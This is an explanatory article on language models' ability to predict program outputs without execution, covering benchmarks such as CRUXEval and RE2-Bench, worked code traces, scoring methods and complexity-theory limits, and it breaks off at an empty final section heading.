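# Predicting What a Program Will Output Without Running It: How Well Language Models Do, and Why It Is Hard to Measure

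## What it means to predict a program's output

Output prediction is the task of stating exactly what a program will return or print on a given input, without running the program. Students do some of this by hand when they trace short loops on paper, as do programmers when they read a function and work out what it will do before they try it. Large language models, which learn from large collections of text and code to predict how a text continues, can attempt the same task. Researchers use this task to find out how much a model can determine about a program's behavior from the source code alone. This ability matters in practice because a model that proposes or repairs code often has to judge what the code does before anyone has run it.

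The task is easy to set and grade, but a good score is much harder to interpret, because a model can reach the right output in quite different ways.

### Programs, states and traces

A program is a list of instructions in a programming language. Its input is the data it receives for a particular run, and its output is what it prints or returns. Tests of output prediction use deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input, so that each question has one right answer.

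A running program stores values in named variables and keeps changing them. The program state is the values of all variables, and the place reached in the code, at one moment. An execution trace lists each line as it runs, with the state after it. The output is usually a very small part of the trace, since a program may pass through thousands of states and print a single number.

What a line does to the program's state depends on the language's semantics, the rules that define the effect of each construct. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formally describes a run as a chain of pairs, each consisting of the code still to run and the current values of the variables. Every rule leads from one pair to the next. For the line `x = 2 + 2`, one rule reduces the sum to 4, another stores 4 under the name `x`, and then no code remains.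 If the rules define `+` as subtraction, which some languages let a programmer do, the same line stores 0.

### A worked example

The loop below comes from *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, an October 2026 benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) that draws 400 cases from Python and C++ programs. The loop is part of a program, listed in the benchmark as abc310_e, that solves a problem from a programming contest on the Japanese site AtCoder. The lines that read the input, omitted here, store a string of zeros and ones in the variable `S`.

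```python
cnt0 = cnt1 = 0             # both counts start at zero
ans = 0                     # the running total
for ch in S:                # take the characters one by one
    if ch == '0':
        dp0 = 1             # next value of cnt0
        dp1 = cnt0 + cnt1   # next value of cnt1
    else:                   # the character is a 1
        dp0 = cnt1
        dp1 = cnt0 + 1
    ans += dp1              # add dp1 to the total
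    cnt0, cnt1 = dp0, dp1   # replace both counts at once
print(ans)
```

On the input 00110 the loop runs five times. The third pass shows how a step works. The character is a 1, so the lines under `else` apply. At that point `cnt0` and `cnt1` are both 1 and `ans` is 1. The new `dp0` is the old `cnt1`, which is 1, and the new `dp1` is the old `cnt0` plus one, which is 2. The total rises from 1 to 3, and the two new values replace the old counts. The whole run looks like this:

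| Characters read | Latest character | cnt0 | cnt1 | ans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

The program prints 9. One mistake is enough to make the answer wrong. Someone who got the first four steps right but misread the last character as a 1 would add 3 instead of 4 and report 8.

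A reader can do all this without knowing what the program is for. The program combines the digits of every unbroken stretch of the input from left to right with NAND, a logical operation that gives 0 when both of its inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. It then counts the stretches that end up as 1. The string 00110 has fifteen stretches, and nine of them end up as 1.

### What a language model does with the question

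In the October 2026 benchmark, the model receives the program and the input as text in a fresh session, with an instruction to determine the exact output. The researchers disable tools, document retrieval and code execution. The model writes its reply one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a symbol. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far. The surrounding software selects one and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. This procedure reserves no storage cell for `cnt0`, so if the model tracks its value at all, that value must be either in the network's internal activity or in the text the model has already written.

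That is why it matters whether the model writes anything before its answer. In direct answering, it starts with the output, here the digit 9. With written reasoning, also called chain of thought, it first writes intermediate steps, which might look much like the table above, and then the output. Developers train reasoning models to write long reasoning of this kind, often hidden from the user. Test results usually label the two conditions as reasoning "off" and "on", but the labels are approximate. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model in the October benchmark, "off" meant the lowest reasoning setting the provider offers.

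To predict a program's output, a model has to work out what an existing program does, whereas to write code it has to find a program that satisfies a description. In the reverse task, input prediction, the model receives the program and an output and must supply any input that produces it. *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) tested both kinds of prediction on short Python functions, and one of its examples shows that a model can succeed at one and fail at the other. The function strips any letters *a* from the end of a string and then any letters *e*. Given "xxxxaaee", it returns "xxxxaa", because the string does not end in *a* when the first instruction runs. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, answered "xxxx", but when asked for an input that produces "xxxxaa", it gave a correct one.

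Output prediction also excludes running the program with a tool. Many current systems let a model send a program to an interpreter, the software that executes it, and read the result. With such a tool, the question about 00110 becomes trivial, and a right answer is evidence of little more than the model's ability to use the tool.

### Three routes to the same answer

Simulation means reaching the output by updating the state step by step, as an interpreter does. The table above is an example. Simulation works for any program whose rules are known, but the work grows with the number of steps, and an error at any step can carry through to the output.

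A shortcut is a valid argument that skips steps, such as a formula for the result of a loop. The NAND loop has one. The two counts always add up to the number of characters read so far, so a 0 in position *i* adds *i* − 1 to the total. Every 0 also leaves `cnt0` at 1, so a 1 that comes directly after a 0 adds 2. If the input is *m* copies of 01, the zeros add 0 + 2 + 4 + … + (2*m* − 2) = *m*(*m* − 1) and the ones add 2*m*, so the output is *m*(*m* + 1). The benchmark includes a run of this program on 501 copies of 01. The formula gives the correct output, 501 × 502 = 251,502, without working out any of the 1,002 states in between. On 00110, the first rule covers all three zeros at once, and only the two ones need separate work.

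Recall means giving the output that a familiar, similar-looking program usually has. This is a realistic possibility here, because a model's training data could easily include the loop and the input together. AtCoder's official solution, en_translator's editorial *E - NAND repeatedly*, contains nearly the same loop, with the counts named `zero` and `one`. A solver's note in Japanese, *ABC310E DP解のメモ* (2023), lists the string 00110 as the contest problem's first sample input.

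A model can reach 9 by any of the three routes, and the answer alone does not show which one it used. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* acknowledges that its accuracy scores cannot show whether a model simulated the updates, derived a formula or recognized the algorithm. The difference matters for other programs, because correct simulation and valid shortcuts follow from the code as written, while recall is reliable only if the program is the one it resembles. Changing `ans += dp1` to `ans += dp0` would leave the program looking almost identical, but it would print 6 instead of 9.

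### How tests score an answer

Most tests of output prediction use exact-match scoring, which marks an answer either right or wrong. The reply 8 to the question about 00110 gets no credit, even if only the last step was wrong. Grading an output is simpler than grading code that a model has written, because there is only one correct value to compare it with. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argued in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that one cannot grade a program by comparing it with a reference solution, because a great many different programs do the same job. They therefore ran each program against unit tests, which check its results on chosen inputs.

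Researchers who require an exact match still have to choose how to compare answers. Gu and colleagues use Python to check whether the predicted value equals the true one, so an extra space inside a list doesn't matter. The October 2026 benchmark compares most text outputs word by word and ignores spacing, but for one group of programs every character must match. Such choices had little effect on its results. Of the 11,151 answers, 12 that were accepted would have been rejected, and five that were rejected would have been accepted, if the researchers had only trimmed blank space from the ends of each answer and compared the rest.

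The usual summary figure is pass@1. It is a special case of pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* answers from the model is correct. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues collect *n* answers to each problem, count the *c* correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

averaged over all problems. C(*a*, *b*) stands for the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, so the fraction is the chance that a random choice of *k* answers contains only wrong ones. When *k* is 1 the formula shrinks to *c*/*n*, the share of answers that are correct. A model that gives 9 in seven of ten attempts has a pass@1 of 70% on that question. As *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out, the estimate assumes that the attempts are independent draws from the same model on the same prompt.

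A pass@1 of 50% on a whole benchmark can therefore describe a model that always answers the same half of the questions correctly, or one that answers every question correctly half the time. Repeated attempts at each question distinguish the two, but they would do little to steady the overall score on the 800 functions of CRUXEval, where the choice of questions contributed about 1.5 percentage points of noise and the randomness of the model's answers only about 0.2. The October 2026 benchmark kept a single answer to each question, so it cannot show how often a model would change its answer on a second attempt.

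### History: the first attempts

The task is older than large language models. In *Learning to Execute*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2014) trained recurrent neural networks to read small synthetic Python programs character by character and produce the integer that each one prints. Recurrent networks read a sequence one element at a time and carry forward a memory of fixed size. The programs contained basic arithmetic, assignments, if-statements and loops, but no nested loops. The networks' answers were often close but wrong. For 5997 − 738, which is 5259, the network with the most successful training schedule gave 5229. Even this overstates the network's ability, because it was given the correct earlier digits before predicting each new one. Zaremba and Sutskever also warned that imperfect prediction could rely heavily on memorization, and wrote that they did not know how much their networks relied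 on it.

Early large language models did poorly too. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin and colleagues (2021) tested whether a model with 137 billion parameters could predict the output of short Python programs on a test input. It was right 16.4% of the time when given only the code, and 27.2% of the time when given two examples of inputs and outputs but no code. No combination of code, description and examples took it past 29%. The researchers concluded that the model was in some sense not really reading the code. Current models can do much better. In the October 2026 benchmark, whose programs come mostly from hard contest problems, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning predicted 93.0% of the outputs correctly on the shorter runs.

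## Tests that ask for the final output

Researchers have often measured output prediction with CRUXEval, a set of short Python functions that Gu and colleagues released in January 2024. The best published score has risen from 81% to 99%, so the test can now show almost no difference between the strongest models. Newer tests take their programs from real software projects, and models predict far fewer of those outputs correctly.

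### How CRUXEval works

Gu and colleagues found it hard to invent short programs on which GPT-4 failed completely, but they noticed that it often failed on random functions that looked reasonable. They therefore had Code Llama 34B, a Meta model with 34 billion parameters, write the functions. They gave it the name of one of 69 built-in Python methods for strings, dictionaries and lists, such as `str.zfill`, which pads a string with zeros. The model had to write a function that used the method, along with five inputs to try. This produced 102,000 functions. The researchers ran them to get the outputs, which gave 489,306 pairs of inputs and outputs.

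They then filtered the results, aiming to keep functions that a good programmer could work out in about a minute without extra memory. Each function had to be 75 to 300 characters long and finish within two seconds. It could not import other code, depend on chance or use decimal fractions. Most integer operations had to include at least one number no greater than 3, and string and list operations at least one argument no longer than 3. These rules keep the test from becoming one of mental arithmetic. From the functions that passed, they drew 800 at random, each 3 to 13 lines long.

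Here is one of them in full, with both of its questions. The comments are added.

```python
def f(nums):
    count = len(nums)              # 5 for the input below
    for i in range(-count+1, 0):   # i is -4, then -3, -2, -1
        nums.append(nums[i])       # copy one item to the end
    return nums

# output prediction: fill in the result
assert f([2, 6, 1, 3, 1]) == ??

# input prediction: fill in any input that works
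assert f(??) == [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3, 6, 6]
```

Python counts negative positions from the end of a list, so `nums[-1]` is the last item. The function is hard to trace because the list grows on every pass. The first pass copies the fourth item from the end, which is 6. The list now has six items, so the second pass copies 3 as the third item from the end, where 1 was before the loop began. The last two passes both copy a 6, and the function returns [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3, 6, 6].

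GPT-4 answered [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 1, 3, 1]. The last four items are what the loop would have added if the list had kept its original length, so the answer is consistent with GPT-4 overlooking the change in length. GPT-4 also failed the reverse question. It proposed the input [2, 6, 1], for which the function returns [2, 6, 1, 6, 6].

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

When the test was released, GPT-4 scored highest of twenty models. Answering directly, it predicted 63% of the outputs and found a valid input for 67% of the functions, while the best open models scored 44% and 47%. When it wrote out its reasoning first, GPT-4 reached 81% on outputs and 75% on inputs.

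Models that were good at writing code were not always good at predicting what it does. WizardCoder 34B, a Code Llama model trained further on data from OpenAI's models, scored 73.2% on HumanEval, a test of writing short functions, up from 53.7% before that training. On CRUXEval, however, it did not do significantly better than Code Llama 34B. Gu and colleagues took this as a sign that training for one coding task may not improve other abilities.

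In autumn 2025 Meta published the Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model it had trained partly on execution traces. *CWM* (2025) gives the model's output-prediction score with written reasoning as 94.3% in a table and 94.0% in the text. When the model answered directly, it scored 66.6%, not far above the 63% that GPT-4 scored answering directly in early 2024. Most of its lead over that GPT-4 score therefore depended on the text it wrote before answering.

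The newest broad set of CRUXEval scores appears to be from March 2026, when *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues) compared the IQuest-Coder models with leading models from other developers, all using written reasoning. A preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly predicted 99.1% of the outputs, missing about seven of the 800.

| Model | Scores published | Direct answering | Written reasoning |
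|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | January 2024 | 63% | 81% |
| Code World Model | autumn 2025 | 66.6% | 94.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | March 2026 | – | 94.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | March 2026 | – | 98.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | March 2026 | – | 99.1% |

Some of the March 2026 figures are implausibly low. GPT-5.1 scored 71.1%, below what GPT-4 scored two years earlier. The "thinking" version of Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, scored 46.9%, while the version without long reasoning scored 89.5%. A limit on the length of replies, or a scoring program that failed to find the answer in them, could produce such numbers. Faults like these rarely raise a score, so the figures near 100% are more informative, unless the models had seen the test items in training.

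Strings seem to cause a disproportionate share of the remaining errors. *Debugging code world models* (2026) reports that the Code World Model scored 85.0% on CRUXEval. Strings made up 46% of the correct outputs but 73% of the wrong predictions, while integers accounted for 11% of the failures and lists for 9%. Strings may be harder because a single token often covers several characters, and many of these functions insert, remove or count single letters.

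CRUXEval is easy for a model that can run code. *Codoku* (2026) describes a pilot study in which GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, worked inside the coding agent OpenCode and could run the functions. It solved all 1,600 tasks, which cover both outputs and inputs, in less than five minutes each.

### The same functions in 19 languages

CRUXEval contains only Python, so a high score on it might reflect knowledge of that one language. *CRUXEVAL-X* (Xu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) translates its functions into 18 other languages, including C++, Java, Rust and Perl. Fixed rules converted the data types and the tests, and language models then translated the functions. Whenever a translation failed its tests, a model tried to repair it using the error message. The researchers corrected the last 38 translations by hand. Each language has more than 600 functions, and 500 functions exist in all 19.

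This design keeps the computation the same while changing the notation. GPT-4o did best of the 24 models, all from 2024 or earlier, with about 70% correct. Models that did well in JavaScript tended to do well in TypeScript, as expected, since TypeScript is JavaScript with type declarations added. Results in Racket, a descendant of Lisp with a very different notation, were consistently the worst and had less in common with results in the other languages.

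Xu and colleagues also tested phi-1 and phi-1.5, two small models trained on no programming language except Python. The models correctly predicted 16% to 26% of outputs in the other languages, compared with 25.6% in Python. This suggests that much of what a model learns about one language carries over to others. Loops, comparisons and list operations look similar in many languages, and the translated functions return the same results for the same inputs.

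The low scores weaken the evidence for transfer, though. On input prediction, phi-1 was right 11.8% of the time in Python and 23.6% of the time in Perl, a language it had not learned. The model is unlikely to have understood Perl twice as well as Python. When scores are this low, differences in how easy an answer is to guess or format may matter as much as any knowledge of the language.

### Why researchers moved to project code

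The filters that make CRUXEval fair also remove much of what ordinary software does. Methods in real projects often call other methods, use libraries whose source is elsewhere, and work on objects with many named parts. In *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings*, Liu, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2025) compared older test sets with real projects on nine measures of complexity and found that the project code was more complex on all nine. CRUXEval's functions never call third-party libraries and almost never call other methods of the same class.

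*CodeSense* (Roy, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, was an early attempt to use such code. The researchers gathered 544 Python, 100 C and 100 Java projects, ran them, recorded the values of variables along the way, and turned the records into 4,495 questions. Some questions concern the output of a whole function. Most are about smaller pieces, such as the result of one statement or a short block, the number of times a loop repeats, or whether two pointers in a C program refer to the same place in memory. To keep the answers manageable, the researchers used only values of basic types, such as numbers, strings and lists, and left out custom types.

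None of the fourteen models tested got more than half of the single-statement Python blocks right. In C, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini both scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best model overall, but its accuracy on three-statement blocks was only 20% in Python and below 10% in C. The models had the most trouble with arithmetic and calls to library functions, and less with comparisons and assignments of constants.

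These results are old, since the models date from 2024 and early 2025. Some questions may also be less fair than others. The library calls came from modules such as `os`, `sys` and `time`, and some functions in those modules return values that depend on the machine or the clock. A model could not work out such a value from the code unless the question supplied it.

### How far scores fall

RE2-Bench, which Liu and colleagues built in December 2025, compares simple and complex code more directly, and with newer models. Some of its 1,200 problems come from four existing test sets: CRUXEval, HumanEval, Avatar (a collection of contest programs) and ClassEval (a set of small classes). The rest come from real Python code in 15 popular open-source projects and in the projects used by SWE-bench, a well-known test of software repair. Each problem consists of a method, the other methods that run when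 it is called, and an input.

The researchers classified a problem as complex if it fell in the top quarter on at least six of their nine measures, and as simple if it fell in the bottom quarter on at least six. They discarded the rest, along with borderline cases. No problem from the older test sets was classified as complex, so all of the complex problems come from real projects.

Many of these methods receive or return custom objects, which Python by default prints as memory addresses. Liu and colleagues' software instead writes out each object's parts as structured text. When a model must predict an object, it receives this structure with the values left blank and fills them in.

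They tested five models with high reasoning, and a second version of each with little or no reasoning, on 250 simple and 250 complex problems. Averaged over all ten, accuracy at output prediction dropped from 72.3% to 36.1%. The five high-reasoning versions scored as follows:

| Model, high reasoning | Simple problems | Complex problems |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.4% | 44.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.6% | 38.4% |
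| GPT-5 mini | 75.2% | 41.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.6% | 37.2% |
| Code World Model | 69.6% | 34.0% |

The scores on the simple problems are well below those on CRUXEval alone, where a preview of Gemini 3 Pro reached 99.1%. The simple group also includes contest programs and small classes, and the two studies used different prompts. Comparing the two columns is more reliable, because each model answered both groups under the same conditions.

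Extra reasoning helped surprisingly little, with the high-reasoning versions ahead by an average of 4.8 percentage points across input and output prediction. This is probably because every prompt included a worked example and an instruction to work through the program step by step, so the models could write intermediate steps even with reasoning switched off.

Part of the drop comes from the form of the answer, since a model may know what a method does and still fail to write out the resulting object correctly. When Liu and colleagues removed the blank structure from the prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 37.2% to 23.2% on the complex problems, but only from 73.6% to 72.4% on the simple ones. The form of the answer cannot explain the whole drop, though, because the models already had the blank structure when they earned the scores in the table. Giving credit for each correct part of an answer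 also raised the average on complex problems only from 36.1% to 40.2%.

Some errors are plain mistakes about the code. One problem uses a method from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. The method takes two values, and near the top it returns `nan` ("not a number") if either value is infinite or `nan`. The input was `nan` and 5, so the correct output was `nan`. Gemini 3 Pro treated the first value as a finite number, continued past the check, found no other condition that applied, and predicted that the method would return nothing. In general, models had the most trouble with nested loops and conditions, and the problems they got wrong involved longer chains of method calls.

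A smaller study found an even larger drop. *Evaluating LLMs Code Reasoning Under Real-World Context* (Liu, 2026) gave the same six models 135 CRUXEval functions and 135 methods from ten Python projects. Average accuracy at output prediction was 80.4% on the CRUXEval functions and 28.2% on the project methods. The reasoning model o4-mini dropped from 91.9% to 28.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 88.9% to 34.1%. With only 135 problems in each set, the choice of problems could shift a score by several points, but that is too little to explain a 52-point drop in the average.

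The two studies suggest that 2025 models lost between half and two-thirds of their accuracy when tested on complex project code instead of short, self-contained functions. Neither study can show how much of that loss comes from any single cause, because project code differs from CRUXEval in length, nesting, library calls and data types at once.

### Questions about the run itself

Two other benchmarks from 2026 use project code but test models on what happens during a run. TraceEval, from May 2026, tests whether a model can tell which functions call which others when a program runs. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning*, recorded these calls in 10,583 Python, JavaScript and Java programs and tested ten models on 2,129 of them. They scored answers by F1, a measure that penalizes both missing calls and invented ones.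 Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average, 72.9%. One of its typical errors was listing calls from branches the program never entered.

SWE-FLUX, from September 2026, covers whole repositories. To build it, Taherkhani, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?*, wrote 480 questions about 12 large Python projects and obtained the answers by running the projects' own tests. The questions cover, for example, how many times a loop runs before it breaks off, or what values three variables hold at certain lines. The best of five models answered 37.7% correctly. It scored lowest, at 6%, on dataflow, meaning where in the code each value was set and later used. The researchers read all 299 of its wrong answers and judged 93% of them to be real misunderstandings of the program rather than formatting slips or small numerical errors.

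These scores don't measure output prediction, so they can't be compared directly with RE2-Bench scores. But they make it less likely that models score low on project code only because they have to write out complicated objects, since many SWE-FLUX answers are short.

### The newest models

As of early December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 appear to have no published output-prediction scores. The newest models with published results seem to be the four in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, from October 2026. On the shorter inputs, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 91.5%, GLM-5.3 87.2% and Qwen3.8-27B 82.0%, all with high reasoning.

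These averages combine two groups of cases with very different scores. Of the 400 cases, 370 use contest programs or textbook algorithms. The other 30 run the same routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analyzing networks, on different inputs. The routine, network simplex, finds the cheapest way to send goods through a network. Each case has two questions about final outputs and two about values during the run, so the NetworkX cases have 120 questions in total. The best model setting answered six of these correctly, all about final outputs. The other six settings answered none correctly.

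DeepSeek V4 Pro's 366 correct answers on the shorter inputs must therefore all have come from the 370 contest and textbook cases (98.9%). GPT-5.6 Sol gave 372 correct answers, at most six of them on NetworkX, so it got at least 366 of the other 370 right. Leading models of 2026 can thus predict the output of hard contest programs almost perfectly when the run is short, but they fail almost completely on this NetworkX library code.

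The researchers acknowledge that a single routine is weak evidence about libraries in general. This one is also an extreme case, because it has far more branching than the textbook algorithms and answers had to match its output character for character. Most ordinary project code falls between the textbook algorithms and this routine, and there do not yet seem to be published output-prediction scores on such code for models as new as GPT-5.6 Sol.

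## What can be known without running a program, and why written steps help

Some wrong predictions come from weaknesses of particular models, and better training may remove them. Other errors would remain for any predictor, whether a person, a language model or another program. Writing down intermediate steps can also help a model, in theory and in practice, predict runs that it gets wrong when it answers directly.

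### Limits on every predictor

No method can determine, for every program and every input, whether the run will ever end. The argument goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936 and begins by supposing the opposite. Suppose that someone has written a function `halts`, which receives the text of a program and an input, always finishes, and returns True if the program would stop on that input and False if it would run forever. Anyone could then write this program:

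```python
def contrary(p):         # p is the text of a program
    if halts(p, p):      # would p stop, given its own text?
        while True:      # if so, run forever
            pass
    return 0             # if not, stop at once
```

When `contrary` runs on its own text, `halts` returns either True or False. If it returns True, meaning that `contrary` will stop, `contrary` enters the endless loop and never stops. If it returns False, `contrary` skips the loop, returns 0 and stops. `halts` is wrong in both cases, so nobody can write a correct `halts`, however much computing time they allow it.

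The same argument rules out a perfect output predictor. A function that returned the output of every run that ends, and "never ends" for every other run, could also be used to decide which runs end. A fully general method can do no better than run the program and wait. That gives the right output if there is one, but someone who has waited a year without an output cannot know whether one will still come.

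Tests of output prediction avoid this problem. Researchers get the correct answers by running the programs, so every run in the test ends. If a run takes *T* steps, a predictor can always find the output by carrying out all of them, as in the table for 00110. The remaining question is whether it can find the output with much less work.

For programs in general, it could not. By the time hierarchy theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965, a computer with somewhat more time can solve problems that no program can solve in the shorter time. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) explains that the classical proof simulates each program that keeps within the shorter time and reverses its output, which gives a problem whose answers differ from those of every such program.

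A similar construction rules out a fast predictor that is always correct. Suppose a function `quick(p, x)` needs at most 500,000 steps to determine whether program `p`, given input `x`, prints 0 within its first million steps. We could then write a program `opposite` that takes a text `p`, calls `quick(p, p)`, and prints 1 if the result is yes and 0 if it is no. When `opposite` runs on its own text, it finishes in little more than 500,000 steps, well within the million that `quick` covers. But if `quick` returns yes, `opposite` prints 1, and if `quick` returns no, it prints 0. Either result is wrong, so no correct `quick` exists.

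For any step limit *T*, not just one million, a method that handles every program needs close to *T* steps on some of them, provided it runs on the same kind of machine. This restricts only methods that must work for all programs, so fast methods may still exist for particular ones.

### Shortcuts through particular programs

The NAND loop from the worked example has a shortcut for *k* copies of 01, the formula *k*(*k* + 1). Someone who did not know the formula could find it by running the loop on the first few copies and writing down the state after each:

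| Copies of 01 read | cnt0 | cnt1 | ans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 20 |

The totals 2, 6, 12 and 20 equal 1 × 2, 2 × 3, 3 × 4 and 4 × 5, which suggests that `ans` is *k*(*k* + 1). The table also suggests that `cnt0` is 2*k* − 2 and that `cnt1` is always 2. Four rows don't prove that these formulas hold for the 501st, but a proof by induction would cover every row. It must show that the formulas hold after one copy, and that if they hold after *k* copies, they also hold after *k* + 1.

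The first row takes care of one copy. Now assume that the pattern holds after *k* copies, and follow the loop through one more:

- The 0 sets `cnt0` to 1 and `cnt1` to (2*k* − 2) + 2 = 2*k*, and adds 2*k* to `ans`.
- The 1 sets `cnt0` to 2*k* and `cnt1` to 1 + 1 = 2, and adds 2 to `ans`.

The total is now *k*(*k* + 1) + 2*k* + 2 = (*k* + 1)(*k* + 2), which is the formula for *k* + 1 copies. The counts fit as well, since 2*k* = 2(*k* + 1) − 2. The proof has to include the counts, even though the program never prints them, because they determine how much the next characters add to the total.

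The formula that gives the output for 501 copies also helps calculate values partway through that run. One question in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* concerns the state after 501 characters, which are 250 copies of 01 and one more 0. The copies contribute 250 × 251 = 62,750, and the extra 0 adds 498 + 2 = 500. The total, 63,250, matches the value the researchers recorded when they ran the program.

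Sometimes a shortcut depends on what the predictor knows. Consider a loop that repeatedly squares a number, keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number *p* each time. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested small language models on this task. If *p* is prime and does not divide the starting number, Fermat's little theorem lets the predictor replace the huge exponent produced by the repeated squaring with its remainder after division by *p* − 1. For example, starting from 3 with *p* = 7, ten squarings raise 3 to the power 1,024. Dividing 1,024 by 6 leaves 4, so the answer is the remainder of 3⁴ = 81 after division by 7, which is 4. If *p* is instead the product of two large primes that the predictor does not know, researchers know of no general way to avoid doing the squarings in sequence.

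### Why a direct answer has limited depth

Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks built as a stack of layers. The network keeps a list of numbers for each token. Each layer updates all the lists at the same time, and each token's update can use what the layer below computed for that token and the ones before it. After the last layer, the network uses the final token's list to compute a probability for each possible next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

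A longer input gives the network more lists to update side by side, but no more layers. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a computation that gets wider but not deeper. A model with 28 layers uses the same 28 whether the NAND loop runs five times or 1,002 times. Each layer may carry out several small steps, but the number it can do in sequence does not grow with the length of the run. If the model has to answer immediately, every step that depends on an earlier result must fit within the fixed number of layers.

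Theorists describe computation of fixed depth with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that pass signals from input to output. The complexity class TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth, the length of the longest path from input to output, is the same for every input size, and whose number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length. Each gate in these circuits computes AND, OR, NOT or MAJORITY, and all but NOT can take any number of inputs. A MAJORITY gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1, which lets the circuit count. Adding a long column of numbers and multiplying two long numbers are both in TC⁰. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results about transformers without written steps place them in this class.

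A program can look sequential and still be in TC⁰, as the NAND loop is for any input, not just copies of 01. What a character adds to `ans` depends only on the position *j* of the latest 0 and the number *r* of ones since then. Two ones in a row always raise both counts by 1, so the character adds *j* − 1 + *r*/2 when *r* is even and (*r* + 3)/2 when *r* is odd. Before the first 0, it adds half the number of ones so far, rounded up. On 00110, the five characters add 0, 1, 2, 2 and 4, for a total of 9. A circuit can find the latest 0 for every position at once, compute all the additions in parallel and sum them. A transformer with suitable weights could therefore, in principle, predict this loop's output without writing anything down.

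It is harder to predict the output of a program that stores five objects in order, rearranges them according to each input symbol, and prints the final order. Five objects have only 120 possible orders, but counting how often each rearrangement occurs is not enough to find the final one, because the sequence matters. Swapping the first two of A, B, C and then the last two gives B, C, A, while the same swaps in reverse order give C, A, B. A fixed number of counting stages can still solve the problem for four or fewer objects, but nobody has found a way to do this for five.

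Barrington proved in 1986 that the five-object problem is as hard as any problem in NC¹, a class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. If TC⁰ circuits could solve the five-object problem, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller, and results about the problem usually depend on that assumption.

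### What written steps add

When a model writes a token, the token becomes part of the input to the next forward pass. Writing *t* tokens therefore gives the model *t* passes in sequence, each of which can start from results that earlier passes have put into the text. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds, depending on how the number of written steps grows with the input length *n*:

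| Written steps | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to log *n* | At most problems that need memory in proportion to log *n* |
| In proportion to *n* | Any task with a fixed number of states, including the five-object problem |
| Up to a power of *n* | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a power of *n* |

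The gains in the lower rows come from a construction in which the transformer imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and writes one token for each step the machine takes. The construction assumes idealized attention that, in each part of a layer, spreads its weight equally over the best-matching positions. It also assumes a small change to how transformers rescale their numbers between layers, and precision that increases with the logarithm of the text length. The upper limits on what transformers can do hold without the changes to the architecture.

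Li and colleagues proved a similar result for transformers that store every number with a fixed number of bits, as real ones do. With *T* written steps, such a transformer can compute anything that a circuit with *T* gates can compute. It writes the value of one gate at a time, and for each new gate it looks up the two values it needs in the text. The lists of numbers inside the network must get slightly longer as the input grows, and the proof allows different weights for each input length. Without written steps, such a model can compute only what AC⁰ circuits can, where AC⁰ is TC⁰ without the MAJORITY gate. AC⁰ circuits cannot determine whether a long string contains an odd or even number of ones, and the proof of this does not depend on any conjecture.

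Written steps do not remove the limits on predictors in general. Merrill and Sabharwal also showed that an ordinary computer needs at most roughly *t*² steps to imitate a transformer that writes *t* tokens, as long as the input is not much longer than *t*. Together with the time hierarchy theorem, this means that a transformer that predicts arbitrary programs needs at least about √*T* tokens for some very long runs of *T* steps. In November 2026, Le and colleagues proved a hierarchy theorem for written steps. For any reasonable budget *r*(*n*) that is at least the input length *n*, raising the budget to a power only slightly above 1, such as 1.01, lets transformers solve problems that no transformer can solve with the original budget.

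### What the theorems leave open

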